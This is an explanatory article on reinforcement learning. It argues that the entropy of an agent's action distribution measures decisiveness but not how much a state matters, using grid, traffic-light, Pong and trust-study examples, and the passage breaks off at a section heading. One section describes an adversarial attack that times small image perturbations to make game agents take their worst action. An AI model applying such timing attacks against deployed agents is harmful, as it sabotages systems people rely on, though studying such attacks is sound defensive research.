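# Decisiveness and importance in agent policies: what the entropy of an action distribution does and does not reveal

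## Policies, action values and entropy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by acting and receiving numerical rewards for the results. A trained agent contains a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in each situation. Depending on the situation, the probability may fall almost entirely on one action or be spread evenly over many. Entropy is the usual measure of how spread out the probabilities are.

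People who try to explain such agents care about two properties of a situation. Decisiveness is how strongly the agent concentrates its probability on a few actions. Importance is how much the outcome depends on which action the agent takes. Entropy measures decisiveness directly, with low entropy meaning high decisiveness. Researchers have often treated it as a measure of importance too, but some take low entropy as the sign that a situation matters, while others take high entropy.

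### States, returns and action values

In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their 2018 textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto describe an agent as acting in a loop. At each time step $t$, the agent receives a state $s_t$, which is its current situation, and picks an action $a_t$. One step later, it receives a numerical reward $r_{t+1}$ and enters a new state $s_{t+1}$.

One example is a five-by-five grid. The state is the square the agent stands on, and the actions are north, south, east and west. A move off the edge leaves the agent where it was and earns a reward of −1. From one special square, A, every move earns +10 and takes the agent to the same square on the bottom edge. A second special square, B, works the same way, with a reward of +5 and a different destination. All other moves earn nothing.

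What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the total reward from a step onward, usually with later rewards discounted:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, in which a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. A smaller $\gamma$ also makes distant losses count for less. A loss fifty steps away keeps about 60 per cent of its size at $\gamma = 0.99$, but only about half of one per cent at $\gamma = 0.9$.

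A policy gives, for each state, a probability for every available action. The probability of action $a$ in state $s$ is usually written $\pi(a \mid s)$. The probabilities in each state sum to 1 and together form that state's action distribution. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) separates deterministic policies, which map each state to a single action, from stochastic ones, which map each state to a distribution. A deterministic policy is the limiting case in which one action in each state has probability 1.

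The last definition is the one that brings in consequences. The action value, or Q-value, is the expected return after taking a given action in a given state and following the policy from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\,\right]$$

Suppose the policy on the grid gives each direction a probability of one quarter in every square, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Sutton and Barto list the expected returns under that policy, which for the neighbours of the centre square are 2.3 (north), 0.7 (west), 0.4 (east) and −0.4 (south). A move from the centre earns no immediate reward, so its action value is 0.9 times the expected return of the square it leads to, which gives 2.07, 0.63, 0.36 and −0.36. Going north is therefore better than going south by about 2.4. From square A, every move earns 10 and leads to the same square, whose expected return is −1.3, so all four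 action values are $10 + 0.9 \times (-1.3)$, or about 8.8. Square A has the highest expected return on the grid, but the agent's choice of action there makes no difference to that return.

### Shannon entropy

Entropy comes from the theory of communication. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, wanted a number for how much choice, or how much uncertainty, there is when one event out of several will happen and only the probabilities are known. He set three requirements. The number should change continuously with the probabilities. Among equally likely events, it should grow as the events become more numerous. And if someone breaks a choice into two successive choices, the total should stay the same, with the second choice weighted by how often it comes up. Only one formula meets all three, apart from the choice of unit. For a policy in state $s$ it reads:

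$$H(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) = -\sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s)\,\ln \pi(a \mid s)$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. An action with probability zero contributes nothing to the sum. Three distributions over four actions cover the range:

| Action distribution | Calculation | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | $-1 \times \ln 1$ | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | $0.250 + 3 \times 0.230$ | about 0.94 |
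| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | $4 \times 0.347 = \ln 4$ | about 1.39 |

The middle row also illustrates the third requirement. We can split the choice into two steps. The first step decides between the favourite action, with probability 0.7, and the other three as a group, with probability 0.3. Its entropy is 0.61. The second step chooses among the three equally likely others and has an entropy of $\ln 3$, about 1.10. It is needed only 30 per cent of the time, so it adds 0.33, and the total is again 0.94.

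Entropy is zero only when one action has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, $\ln n$ for $n$ actions, when all are equally likely. For the agent on the grid, which has four actions, the maximum is 1.39 nats and means complete indifference. For a language model that chooses among 100,000 possible next words, the maximum is about 11.5 nats, and an entropy of 1.39 would mean that the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

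The formula uses only the action probabilities, not rewards or outcomes. It also doesn't matter which action has which probability, so a policy that puts 0.7 on the best action and a policy that puts 0.7 on the worst both have an entropy of 0.94. On the grid, the policy that treats all directions alike has an entropy of 1.39 both in the centre square, where a wrong move is much worse than the right one, and on square A, where no move can be wrong. The action values are needed to tell the two squares apart.

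Shannon made a similar distinction in his own subject, calling the meaning of messages "irrelevant to the engineering problem". In reinforcement learning, it is more tempting to read extra meaning into an entropy value. Taricco (2026), in *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a review of how the field uses entropy, warns that the same value can have different implications depending on what the probabilities range over. Even for a single kind of agent, such as a language model, low entropy over the next word may come from confident reasoning, from training that narrowed the model too early, or from overfitting.

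### How a policy comes to spread its probability

An action distribution is partly a product of the method that made it. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. In the simplest version, which *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out, the agent keeps one adjustable number $\theta(s,a)$ for every action in every state, and a function called the softmax turns the numbers into probabilities:

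$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\theta(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\theta(s,a'))}$$

The exponential makes every term positive and the division makes them sum to 1. For example, scores of 1.95, 0, 0 and 0 give the distribution 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1. Training then changes the scores. In REINFORCE, the classic algorithm of this family, the agent shifts its parameters after each episode towards repeating each action it took, by an amount proportional to the return that followed. The update also divides by the action's current probability. Otherwise, as Sutton and Barto explain, an action could end up favoured merely because the agent takes it often and so updates it often.

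Other agents learn action values first, then derive the probabilities by dividing each value by a number called the temperature and applying the softmax. In the centre square of the grid, with the action values above, a temperature of 1 gives north a probability of 66 per cent, and a temperature of 0.1 gives it more than 99.99 per cent. The designer sets the temperature, and lowering it here greatly reduces the entropy without changing how much the choice of action matters in that square.

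A language model is also a policy, as *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains. The state is the text so far, the actions are the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the model's vocabulary, and a softmax in the final layer gives the probabilities. Software then either draws the next token at random according to these probabilities or takes the most probable one (greedy decoding).

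A greedy policy in general is one that always takes the action it rates highest. It has zero entropy in every state, since one action always has probability 1. This holds even on square A, where the four action values tie, provided the agent breaks ties by a fixed rule such as taking the first action on the list. Such an agent goes north from A every time, with perfect regularity and for no reason. (With greedy decoding there are two distributions to keep apart. The probabilities the model computes may still be spread out; the rule that picks the token has zero entropy.)

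Training for return alone also pushes stochastic policies toward low entropy. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* includes a theorem that the softmax policy-gradient method, with a small enough constant step size, converges to the best achievable return from every state. So wherever one action is even slightly better than the rest, its probability must approach 1 and the entropy must approach zero. Real training stops before reaching this limit, but Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, note that ordinary return maximisation can still yield essentially deterministic policies. They therefore used maximum-entropy training, which rewards a policy for spreading out its action probabilities as well as for return.

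### Why an explanation has to choose states

Single states matter in practice because people have to decide whether to rely on an agent, and averages help them only so far. Huang and colleagues imagine a passenger who hears that a self-driving car has covered more than a million miles without an accident but still doesn't know which situations it handles badly. Watching the agent would help, but most of what it does is dull. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) points out that a car may sit in traffic for an hour, and a viewer may give up or stop paying attention before seeing anything revealing.

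A person or an algorithm therefore has to choose which states to show. Huang and colleagues ran each of two driving policies for 10,000 time steps and showed people ten states from each. Amir and Amir ran an agent through 50 simulated games of Ms. Pac-Man and kept five clips of 40 states. Such summaries are now an established branch of the field. Saulières's review of more than 250 papers lists them as one of four ways to explain a whole policy.

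The choice of clips in a summary can change what people conclude about an agent. Amir and Amir trained three Pac-Man agents for different lengths of time, showed 40 participants summaries of two agents at a time, and asked which one they would want to play on their behalf. The summaries showed either the first clips of play, random clips, or clips around the states where the choice of action mattered most according to the agent's own action values. With the last kind of summary, the odds of choosing the better agent were about twelve times as high as with the first clips and about 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The first clips misled people most when the gap in skill was widest. Amir and Amir suspect that the best agent looked reckless because it took more risks early in the game.

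Their participants were poor judges of how much they had learned. When comparing the agent trained for 400 episodes with the one trained for 2,000, people chose better with the selected clips than with random clips but felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest this is likely because viewers of a short summary do not know what it left out. Viewers therefore depend on the rule that selects the clips. *From Actions to Words* (2025), which proposes written summaries of policies, still uses this rule as the baseline in a user study.

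A selection rule can look for states where the agent is sure of its action or states where the choice of action matters. Amir and Amir focus on the second, using the example of a driver. In a city, taking this turn or the next may lead to much the same arrival time, while missing a highway exit can mean a long delay. The importance of the choice does not depend on how firmly the driver has settled on a turn. Huang and colleagues call the states worth showing "critical states" and offer a formula for each criterion, based on entropy for the first and action values for the second.

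It is much easier to measure how decisive a policy is than to find out where its choice of action matters. The policy already produces action probabilities, so anyone with access to them can compute the entropy for every state the agent visits. Finding out where the choice matters requires knowing what would have followed from actions the agent did not take. This means either using action values, which some agents don't learn and which may be inaccurate in those that do, or returning to the same state and trying a different action.

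## Two properties that come apart: a traffic-light example

An agent can be decisive in states that don't matter, so its action probabilities are not enough to identify the states that do. That also requires knowing what would have followed from the actions it did not take. An environment with three states and four actions shows this, and it is small enough to check every number by hand.

### Definitions

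Entropy measures decisiveness, which is a property of the policy's output, while importance is a property of the outcomes of the available actions. Spielberg and Azaria (2022), in *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning*, call importance "criticality" and define it as how much the choice of action in a state affects the expected return. They compare it to a driving teacher who sees an obstacle ahead and tells the student to watch out, without saying whether to brake or which way to steer. The teacher can warn the student without knowing what the student is about to do or how sure the student is.

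The simplest formula for importance subtracts the worst action value in a state from the best:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Both terms include every available action, even those the policy is unlikely to take. *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (2020) uses a different formula to measure the spread of the values, but it also gives all actions equal weight, regardless of the policy's probabilities.

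Importance is measured in units of reward, such as points in a game, and entropy in nats. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, think the unit matters to users because a difference between action probabilities does not show how severe a mistake's consequences would be.

The policy does affect importance in one way, since an action value assumes that the agent follows its policy afterwards. Spielberg and Azaria's example is a basketball player with the chance of a three-point shot. The moment matters less for a novice, who will probably miss, than for a professional. (Some authors also use the word in another sense. In Sequeira and Gervasio (2023), in *IxDRL*, a toolkit for analysing trained agents, the "long-term importance" of a situation is its expected return. By that standard square A on the grid, where no choice matters,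 would be the most important of all.)

Decisiveness and importance can each be high or low, which gives four combinations:

| | Much depends on the choice | Nothing depends on the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Low entropy | One action is right and the policy takes it | The policy has a habit, or only one action is possible |
| High entropy | Several actions are fine, at least one is bad | All actions are equal and the policy has no favourite |

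People who treat low entropy as a sign of importance are thinking of the top left and bottom right cells. Video games have many examples of both. Grushin and colleagues point out that in Pong, it may not matter which way the paddle moves while the ball is far away, because there is time to correct a mistake, but a wrong move when the ball is close can lose the point. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) makes a similar observation about the racing game Enduro, where steering left or right matters only when a collision is imminent. If an agent steered at random on an empty road and precisely in traffic, its entropy would fall whenever importance rose.

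Some trained agents do behave like this at times. *Graph Convolutional Policy for Solving Tree Decomposition via Reinforcement Learning Heuristics* (2019) describes an agent that has to find a good order for removing the nodes of a graph one at a time. Towards the end, only nodes that all connect to one another remain. Any order is then equally good, and the agent's action distribution becomes uniform. The traffic light illustrates the other two combinations of decisiveness and importance.

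### Three lights

The environment comes from *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024). A traffic light is red, yellow or green, and at each step the agent goes up, left, down or right. The agent gets a positive reward for going up on green, a negative reward for going up on red, and zero reward for any other move. The next light is random, regardless of the agent's move, and is green about 5 per cent of the time.

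The agent always goes up on green and left on yellow. On red, it picks left, down or right with equal probability. This policy is optimal because it collects every reward and avoids every penalty.

The paper gives only the signs of the rewards. Suppose they are +1 and −1, and that red comes up 50 per cent of the time and yellow 45 per cent. The agent then earns 0.05 per step on average. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected return from the next step onward is 0.05 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.5, which is worth 0.45 now. Every action in every state leads to the same 0.45, so the action values differ only in the immediate reward:

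| Light | Action probabilities (up, left, down, right) | Entropy in nats | Action values (up, left, down, right) | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 | 0 |
| Green | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 | 1 |
| Red | 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | ln 3, about 1.10 | −0.55, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 | 1 |

The 0.45 cancels in the last column, so importance here does not depend on the discount factor or on how often each light comes up.

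When the light is yellow, the agent decisively goes left every time, even though the choice is unimportant and it could do anything else without losing a point. When the light is red, the agent is indecisive about an important choice. It spreads its probability over three actions because all three are harmless, while the fourth would lose it a full point. Picking out low-entropy states as important would select yellow and green but miss red, and picking out high-entropy states would find red but miss green. No rule based on entropy alone can identify the important states, because yellow and green have the same entropy but only green is important.

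Other measures that use only action probabilities have the same problem. Sequeira and Gervasio's toolkit scores the two properties separately, both on a scale from −1 to 1. "Confidence" is a rescaled entropy, and "riskiness" is meant to be the difference between the best and worst action values. But the agents they studied had learned a policy directly, without action values, so they substituted the difference between the two largest action probabilities, which they expected to be similar to confidence in most cases. For the traffic-light agent, confidence is 1 on yellow and green and −0.58 on red. The substitute for riskiness is 1 on yellow and green, the highest possible score, and −1 on red, the lowest.

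Weighting the action values by how likely the agent is to take each action, a possible refinement that Spielberg and Azaria suggest, does not help either. At each light, all the actions this agent ever takes have the same value, so the weighted variance is zero at all three lights. The penalty on red does not affect the variance because the agent never takes the action that incurs it.

### How average entropy picks the wrong model

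Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use the example to criticise a way of judging explanations. Their method summarises an agent as a "policy graph". To build one, an observer sorts the situations the agent meets into a manageable number of groups and counts how often it takes each action in each group. There are many ways to sort the situations, and a natural way to compare them is by average action entropy, which is the entropy within each group weighted by how often the agent is in it. When it is low, the group is a good predictor of the next action.

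Suppose a model can sort the lights into only two groups. One model keeps green separate and merges red with yellow. An agent acting from this model would always go up on green and never on red, so it would still be optimal. The other model keeps red separate and merges yellow with green. In the merged group, the original agent goes left nine times out of ten and up one time in ten. An agent acting from this model would therefore go up on only a tenth of the green lights and earn 0.005 per step, compared with 0.05 for the original agent.

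By average entropy, the second model still comes out better. The paper gives 0.89 for the first and 0.71 for the second. The first figure is slightly wrong, as the calculation shows:

| Model | Groups | Share of time × entropy | Average in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | red or yellow; green | 0.95 × 0.89 + 0.05 × 0 | 0.85 |
| Second | red; yellow or green | 0.50 × 1.10 + 0.50 × 0.33 | 0.71 |

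The printed 0.89 is the entropy of the merged red and yellow group before weighting by the 95 per cent of the time the agent spends there. Two smaller inconsistencies are that the paper's formula uses base-2 logarithms while its figures are in nats, and that its wording suggests yellow, not red, has the 50 per cent share, which would make the averages 0.80 and 0.66. None of this affects the argument, because the second model has the lower entropy in every version.

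With all three lights kept separate, the average entropy is 0.55. Merging red with yellow adds 0.30, while merging yellow with green adds only 0.16, because green is rare and the confusion seldom affects a prediction. It does affect the only prediction that earns the agent a reward, but the entropy formula doesn't include rewards.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues consider two fixes. The first is to take an unweighted average over the groups. This gives 0.45 for the first model and 0.71 for the second, which ranks them correctly, but they warn that it biases the measure heavily towards infrequent states. Those states may be trivial. The second is to compute entropy only over states that a heuristic marks as critical. A heuristic that selects low-entropy states will leave out the red light. They prefer to measure how likely the agent is to reach goals that people have written down for it. Gimenez-Abalos,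 Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues develop this approach further in *Policy Graphs and Intention* (2025).

### Decisive states where nothing is at stake

After the yellow light, the simplest example is a forced move, where a state has only one legal action. Every policy has zero entropy there, and the best action is also the worst, so the choice doesn't matter. In Spielberg and Azaria's Road-Tree environment, an agent travels down branching roads. They assign a criticality of zero to the states with a single action, which are the majority, and one to the junctions. Chess players also call a move forced when there are other legal moves but all of them lose. A good policy would have zero entropy here too, even though the stakes are as high as they can be in chess.

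Lost positions belong here too. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, study agents that must stay out of certain failure states. They call a state unviable if the agent will end up in failure from there no matter what it does, like a car that is already too close to a wall to stop or turn. If all that counts is whether the agent fails, its choice in an unviable state has no importance. A greedy policy will nevertheless go on choosing one action with probability 1. (With discounting, the agent still has something to gain by putting the failure off.)

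Habits of choosing among equally good actions are harder to spot from outside, because they look like preferences. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) describes a two-player game where such habits form. Alice sees a cat or a dog and can signal "on" or "off" to Bob, who then guesses the animal for a reward of +10 if right and −10 if wrong. Alice can also show Bob the animal for a reward of −3, and either player can quit for a reward of 1. "On" and "off" are equally good signals for a cat, but trained policies still settle on one code or the other unless training rewards entropy strongly enough. Players who have learned different codes are incompatible.

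But this kind of habit becomes important once Bob has learned that "on" means cat. A wrong signal from Alice then turns +10 into −10, so the importance of her choice is 20. By contrast, nothing ever comes to rely on the agent going left at the yellow light.

Exact ties are probably uncommon outside toy examples, but near-ties are not. Wang and colleagues report that for an agent trained on the submarine game Seaquest, the best and second-best actions differed in value by about 0.04 on average, while the average value of a state was about 15. With a gap that small, a little noise in training can change which action ranks first. A greedy agent will then take the new favourite as regularly as it took the old one. (A third action might still be much worse than both, so the state itself may be important even if the preference between the top two is not.)

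### Indecisive states where much is at stake

The red light is an example of a common pattern in which several actions are safe and one is disastrous. Massiani and colleagues state that if a policy must never take an unsafe action in such a state, its entropy can be at most the logarithm of the number of safe actions. On red, three actions are safe, and the agent's entropy is ln 3, exactly this limit.

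The limit gets less informative as the number of actions grows. Take a state with ten actions, one of them fatal. A policy that chooses uniformly among the nine safe actions has an entropy of 2.20 nats and never takes the fatal one. A policy that chooses uniformly among all ten has an entropy of 2.30 nats and about a 65 per cent chance of taking the fatal action within ten such steps. With a hundred actions, one of them fatal, the difference in entropy between the two policies shrinks to 0.01 nats. An observer who saw only the entropy could easily mistake the policy that avoids the fatal action for the one that chooses uniformly among all the actions.

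Driving on a straight, empty road is an awkward case for the definition of importance. Spielberg and Azaria note that the situation seems uncritical, since changing speed or turning the wheel modestly has no real effect, yet a sudden sharp turn could put the car into a wall. If importance is the value of the best action minus the value of the worst, nearly every moment of the drive is important. If it is the plain variance of the action values, importance is low because most of the actions are harmless. Which measure is better depends on its purpose. A person choosing clips for a summary would not want hours of empty road, while an engineer worried about a faulty steering signal might want to know that a sharp turn could cause a crash.

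In rock-paper-scissors, a player has a reason to be indecisive. The safe strategy is to play each move a third of the time, which gives an entropy of 1.10 nats, the maximum for three actions. A player who always plays rock will lose every round to an opponent who notices. The high entropy itself therefore helps the player, whereas the agent gains nothing from its three-way split on red.

The importance of a single move depends on the opponent. Count a win as 1 and a loss as −1. If the opponent plays each move a third of the time, all three moves have an expected value of zero, so the importance, which is the best value minus the worst, is also zero. The choice still decides who wins the round, but no move is better than another until the opponent's move is known. Against someone who plays rock 40 per cent of the time and the other two moves 30 per cent each, paper is worth 0.1 and scissors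 −0.1, so the importance is 0.2. Against someone who always plays rock, it is 2. A cautious player who does not know which of these opponents they face will play each move equally often, with an entropy of 1.10 in all three cases.

### Should an agent be indifferent when nothing depends on its choice?

One might object that the yellow light shows a quirk of this agent rather than a problem with entropy. The agent has no reason to prefer left on yellow, so a sensible agent would choose all four directions with equal probability. Its entropy on yellow would then be 1.39, the highest of the three lights.

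But nothing in the idea of an optimal policy requires this. The expected return from a state is the average of its action values, weighted by the policy's probabilities:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

On yellow, all four actions have a value of 0.45, so the average is 0.45 whatever their probabilities. An optimal policy must give zero probability to any action worse than the best one, but it can divide the probability among the best actions in any way. Its entropy can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 1.39 on yellow and from 0 to 1.10 on red. On green, the only light with a single best action, its entropy must be 0.

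The theory does not determine which action to take when several are optimal, so whoever writes the algorithm has to choose a rule. *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process* (2025) adds an explicit tie-breaking rule for such cases and mentions choosing randomly among the optimal actions as one suitable option. A fixed rule would do equally well in terms of return.

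The choice of tie-breaking rule can reverse the apparent relationship between entropy and importance. Suppose a second agent picks at random among all four directions on yellow, always goes left on red and always goes up on green. Its entropies on yellow, green and red are 1.39, 0 and 0, so the two lights that matter are exactly the ones with low entropy. The original agent's entropies are 0, 0 and 1.10. Both agents are optimal, and each light has the same importance for both. Someone who studied only the second agent might conclude that low entropy is an excellent sign of importance, but the pattern comes from how that agent breaks ties.

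Suppose we grant the objection anyway, and the agent splits its probability evenly over all the best actions in every state. The entropies are then 1.39 for yellow, 0 for green and 1.10 for red. Yellow has the highest entropy, but red is not far behind, although it is as important as green. Ideal indifference on yellow doesn't fix this, because on red the agent is right to be indifferent among three actions but would be badly wrong to include the fourth.

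If an optimal policy has entropy above zero, at least two actions tie for best. The tree-decomposition paper interprets its agent's entropy this way, as evidence that many choices lead to equally good orderings, and states its assumption that the learned policy is close to the distribution of solutions. Zero entropy does not rule out a tie, because an agent may always choose the same one of the tied actions. Knowing that actions tie for best also does not show how bad the worst action is.

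A designer can make indifference part of the goal by using maximum-entropy training. An even split on yellow is then strictly better than always going left, so the original agent is no longer optimal. But this is an extra requirement, and how closely a trained policy meets it depends on how heavily the designer weights entropy.

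## The proposal that low entropy marks a critical state

Using low entropy to find important states assumes that an agent is indifferent whenever nothing depends on its choice, so a strong preference is a sign that something does. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) apply this reasoning to well-trained agents in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They argue that if such an agent's action distribution is uniform, all actions are equally good, but if the agent strongly prefers one action, taking it is critical because any other action will reduce the reward.

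### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A well-trained agent concentrates its probability on an action only if the alternatives are worse.
2. If the alternatives are worse, the outcome depends on the choice.
3. So if a well-trained agent concentrates its probability on an action, the outcome depends on the choice.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the second premise is close to a definition of importance. The weak point is the claim that a well-trained agent concentrates probability on one action only when the alternatives are worse. The agent at the yellow light is a counterexample, and the claim is plausible only under maximum-entropy training.

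Even then, the other actions may be only slightly worse. If two actions differ in value by only 0.05, an agent with a temperature of 0.01 will still take the better one more than 99 per cent of the time.

The argument also leaves out the converse of its conclusion. It concludes that states with a concentrated distribution are important, but sorting states into critical and uncritical with an entropy threshold also requires that all important states have such a distribution. Lin and colleagues' point about uniform distributions doesn't establish this, because it covers only agents that treat all the actions alike. It doesn't cover the traffic-light agent, which on red treats three actions alike and avoids the fourth.

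### Choosing when to attack

Lin and colleagues wanted to find out how easily an attacker could make a game-playing agent fail. The attacker slightly alters the image the agent sees, so that the agent picks a bad action. An earlier attack did this at every time step, which makes it easier to detect. Lin and colleagues wanted to alter only a few images and so had to work out which steps were worth attacking. An exact answer is out of reach, since an episode of $L$ steps has $2^L$ possible sets of steps to attack, and each attack changes what the agent sees afterwards. They used a simple score instead, the probability of the agent's most likely action minus that of its least likely one:

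$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(a \mid s) - \min_a \pi(a \mid s)$$

The attacker attacks whenever the score reaches a chosen threshold, and tries to make the agent take its least likely action instead of its most likely one. In one game of Pong, an attack at step 84, when the ball was close to the paddle, made the agent move down instead of up and miss the ball. An attack at step 25, when the ball was far away, had no effect on the reward.

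They tested the method on five Atari games, using agents trained with A3C, which learns a policy directly, or DQN, which learns action values. On average, attacking 25 per cent of the steps reduced the reward as much as attacking all of them.

This is evidence that the score identifies steps where a wrong action does harm. But the comparison is with attacking every step rather than the same number of randomly chosen steps, so it is hard to tell how much of the reduction in attacks comes from good timing. Once the agent's reward is as low as it can go, further attacks can't lower it, so attacking a random quarter of the steps might have been enough in some games. For the same reason, the result doesn't show that attacking the low-scoring steps would have been harmless.

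For the traffic-light agent, the score is 1 on yellow, 1 on green and 0.33 on red. An attacker with a threshold of 0.5 would strike on yellow and green, which make up half of all steps. If every attack succeeded, the agent would lose an average of 0.05 per step, all of it from green. Attacking only on red would also affect half of all steps, but the agent would lose 0.5 per step, ten times as much, because its least likely action on red is the one with the penalty.

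DQN agents have no action probabilities, so Lin and colleagues computed some by applying a softmax with a temperature of 1 to the action values. With the traffic light's action values, the result is 0 on yellow, 0.30 on green and 0.19 on red. Yellow is no longer wrongly rated as important, and red scores well above it. The formula is the same, but its inputs now depend on the consequences of each action. The DQN experiments are therefore evidence for a rescaled measure of importance, and only the A3C experiments bear on decisiveness.

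The DQN agents were also easier to harm than the A3C agents in most or all of the games except Pong. Lin and colleagues suggest that this is because A3C produces stronger agents. The experiment cannot rule out another explanation, which is that action values helped the attacker time its attacks better.

### Critical states as a guide for passengers

A year later, Huang and colleagues turned the same idea into a definition. Their critical states are all those in which the entropy of the action distribution is below some threshold $t$:

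$$C_\pi = \{\, s \mid H(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) < t \,\}$$

They call low entropy a natural definition of a critical state, since a policy or a person in such a state greatly prefers a few actions to all the others. They also describe critical states as those where a few actions have high value and most have mediocre or low value. They used maximum-entropy training to make the policy act randomly wherever its choice has little effect on the return. If the policy does so, the two descriptions agree. Neither description fits the red light, where most actions are fine and one is bad.

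For agents that learn action values, they instead call a state critical if the best action's value exceeds the average over all actions by more than a threshold, so that acting at random would be much worse than acting optimally. They found this definition more reliable in practice, because a policy may raise its entropy by exploiting features of the environment such as action clipping.

Clipping means that the environment replaces any action outside the permitted range with the nearest permitted one. Suppose a car accepts steering commands from −1 to 1. A policy with no preference among these commands picks evenly from the range and has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. A policy that picks evenly between −3 and −1 has the same entropy because its range is equally wide, but the environment changes every one of its commands to −1, so the car always steers fully to the same side.

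The definition is meant to help people decide how far to trust a robot. Before using the robot, a person reviews the states it treats as critical and what it does in them, and can reject the robot if something is wrong. The robot may treat a state as critical when it isn't, such as one where a car brakes despite having plenty of space ahead. It may also miss a critical state, such as approaching a red light, or take the wrong action in a state it correctly treats as critical.

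A person who accepts the robot can also use the list to decide when to take control. Huang and colleagues distinguish three cases:

| Does the person think the state is critical? | Does the robot treat it as critical? | What the person should do |
|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Leave the robot alone, since the choice doesn't matter |
| Yes | Yes | Trust the robot, having already approved what it does there |
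| Yes | No | Take control immediately |

The last row depends on the assumption that a robot with high entropy in a state hasn't learned that the state is critical. With a threshold of 0.5 nats, the traffic-light agent's list would contain yellow and green but not red. A passenger following these rules should reject the agent, or at least take control at every red light, even though the agent is optimal and never goes up on red.

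A mistake in the list does not always reveal something the policy has failed to learn. The traffic-light agent has learned everything there is to learn about red, and its entropy there is high because it has three good options. This weakens a possible defense of the definition, that the list is supposed to show what the policy treats as critical, not what really is, and that mistakes are useful because they reveal gaps in what the policy has learned. If the agent were also indifferent on yellow, a threshold between 1.10 and 1.39 would produce the right list, but a user would have to know the number of harmless actions to set that threshold.

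Huang and colleagues leave open how people should treat a policy that performs very well but has the wrong critical states. They suspect people shouldn't trust it, because it will probably fail in some situations it didn't encounter in training. That seems reasonable if the critical states are identified from accurate action values, but if they are identified from entropy, the wrong states may only reflect how the policy chooses between equally good actions.

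### What the two user studies tested

The first of Huang and colleagues' two studies examined how people react to mistakes in a list of critical states. They recruited 72 people online and assigned them to six groups. Five groups each saw a different set of critical states for a policy that plays Pong. One set was correct, one left out a critical state, two included a state that wasn't critical (one a mild case, the other a clear one), and one showed a wrong action. The sixth group saw no states and was told only that the policy won 95 per cent of the time. Everyone then looked at six moments in the game and said whether they would take control. People agreed that only two of the six were critical.

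Only the wrong action had a clear effect. People who saw it trusted the policy less than those who saw the correct set, were less willing to use it and were more likely to think it needed help (p < 0.0001 for each). They also took control more often in two of the six moments, one critical and one weakly critical. Missing and unnecessary critical states, two of the three mistakes the method is meant to reveal, did not reduce stated trust. People who saw sets with these mistakes took control only slightly more often in the two critical moments (p = 0.11). Even among people who saw the correct set, almost half took control in a critical moment when they didn't need to.

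The second study used two policies that Huang and colleagues had trained to steer a car past slower traffic on a simulated highway. One trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed about once every 700 time steps, while the other trained for 3,000 and crashed about once every 640. Some crashes were unavoidable because the car could steer but not brake. The crash rates were close, but the less trained policy failed in a few simple situations that the other could handle.

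The researchers took the most critical tenth of the states each policy encountered, sorted them into ten clusters of similar states, and kept the most critical state from each cluster. Of the sixty participants, a third saw these ten states for each policy, a third saw random states, and a third saw a minute of driving. All participants then rated how likely they would be to take control in nine situations, seven of which were critical.

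People who had seen the critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). The other two groups showed no such difference. The results for self-reported trust were less clear. People who had seen the critical states tended to prefer the better policy, but the difference between the groups was weak (p = 0.1), and no follow-up test was significant. They agreed significantly more with the better policy's choice of critical states than with the worse policy's (p = 0.01).

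People who had seen critical states were also less likely overall to take control from either policy. Huang and colleagues present this as a gain in trust. That is probably right for the better policy, but with a policy that fails in simple traffic, people may also be stepping in too rarely.

Neither study tests whether low entropy picks out critical states, so neither is evidence for the entropy threshold. In the Pong study, the researchers put the sets together by hand. In the driving study, they appear to have used action values, a method they had already found more reliable. According to a footnote, they divided the steering range into 200 possible actions to compute critical states from the learned action-value function. The studies support showing people critical states, and the driving study gives some support to finding them with action values.

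### A study that did use entropy

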